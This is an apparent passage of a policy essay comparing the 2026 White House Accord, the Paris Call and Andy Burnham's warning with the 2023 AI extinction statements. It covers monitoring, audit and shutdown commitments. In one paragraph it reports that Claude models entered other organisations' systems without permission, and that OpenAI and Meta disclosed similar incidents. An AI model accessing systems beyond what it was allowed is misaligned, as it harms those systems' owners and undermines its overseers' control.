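On 14 September, during the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sat with him at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

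1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

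Earlier incidents directly prompted the clause on unintended access. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The Accord created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors.

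Biden had obtained voluntary promises from four of the same companies in July 2023. The new promises were more specific about who should check the companies' work. Trump therefore secured closer oversight, at least on paper, than Biden's voluntary commitments had, even though he called the existential threat a hoax and Biden had spoken of "enormous danger". But Trump had dropped Biden's binding rule.

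### The Paris Call

Macron's meeting on 9 November produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people took part, including Altman, Amodei and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, including the newly added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

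The signatories named "loss of control" as a danger, together with misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, alerts about serious incidents and secure channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promised mechanisms, such as "pauses", to shut down models under their control, even during training. In 2023, companies had rejected the pause letter's call to halt training. Some of them now promised to have the ability to halt it, but kept the decision for themselves.

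The French safety group CeSIA rightly complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no common limit on risk, so no signatory has said what would make it use the shutdown mechanism. At Seoul, each company had at least been asked to define such a limit. The French version, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits the word. Without verification, one company cannot know whether another has paused.

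### Is it the same claim?

The Paris Call describes recognizably the same danger that Hinton and Bengio described in 2023, but the referent object is different. The signatories wrote of protecting "citizens, businesses and institutions" and did not use the words "humanity", "existential" or "extinction". The Accord covers loss of control only as a fault that a company's auditors should catch. The audience has changed too. In 2023 scientists addressed governments, while in these documents governments mostly address companies, several of which had helped give the original warning.

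| Warning or response | Said to be in danger | Who has to act | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Humanity, by implication | Nobody named | None |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Software and the services that depend on it | Anthropic and selected organizations | Restricted release |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Other computer systems, and people exposed to cyber, biological or chemical attack | Six companies | Voluntary controls and audits |
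| Paris Call, November 2026 | Citizens, businesses and institutions | Governments and companies | Shared evaluation, alerts and shutdown mechanisms |
| Burnham's warning, November 2026 | Human control over AI | G20 governments | An agreement in 2027 |

The claim about humanity continued to appear elsewhere. Coxon and Hinton made it in September, and the Party journal *Qiushi* made it in November. Basu reports that it even appeared in Anthropic's leaked prospectus, as a warning to investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus so that investors cannot later claim they were not told, and an investor's remedy is not to buy the shares. Its inclusion there suggests that the extinction warning had become thoroughly routine.

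The closest official revival came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that nations must urgently agree on a principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He read aloud from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go and whether AI could eventually improve itself without people.

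The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham added that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

Sunak had relied on a one-sentence statement signed by scientists and company heads, while Burnham could cite a government body that Sunak had founded three years earlier to prevent surprises. That body had no power to stop a model, but it survived two changes of prime minister and a change of name, and then supplied the next warning. This is the strongest evidence that the acceptance of 2023 did not simply disappear.

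Burnham's remedy was nevertheless much like Sunak's. He proposed an international agreement and postponed a domestic law, while MPs pressed for stronger oversight at home, as the Commons technology committee had in 2023. He told Macron on 9 November that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026). The G20's most recent text on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), was published in North Carolina in September under American chairmanship and opens with AI's promise for productivity and industrial growth. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control only if it brings in both the United States and China.
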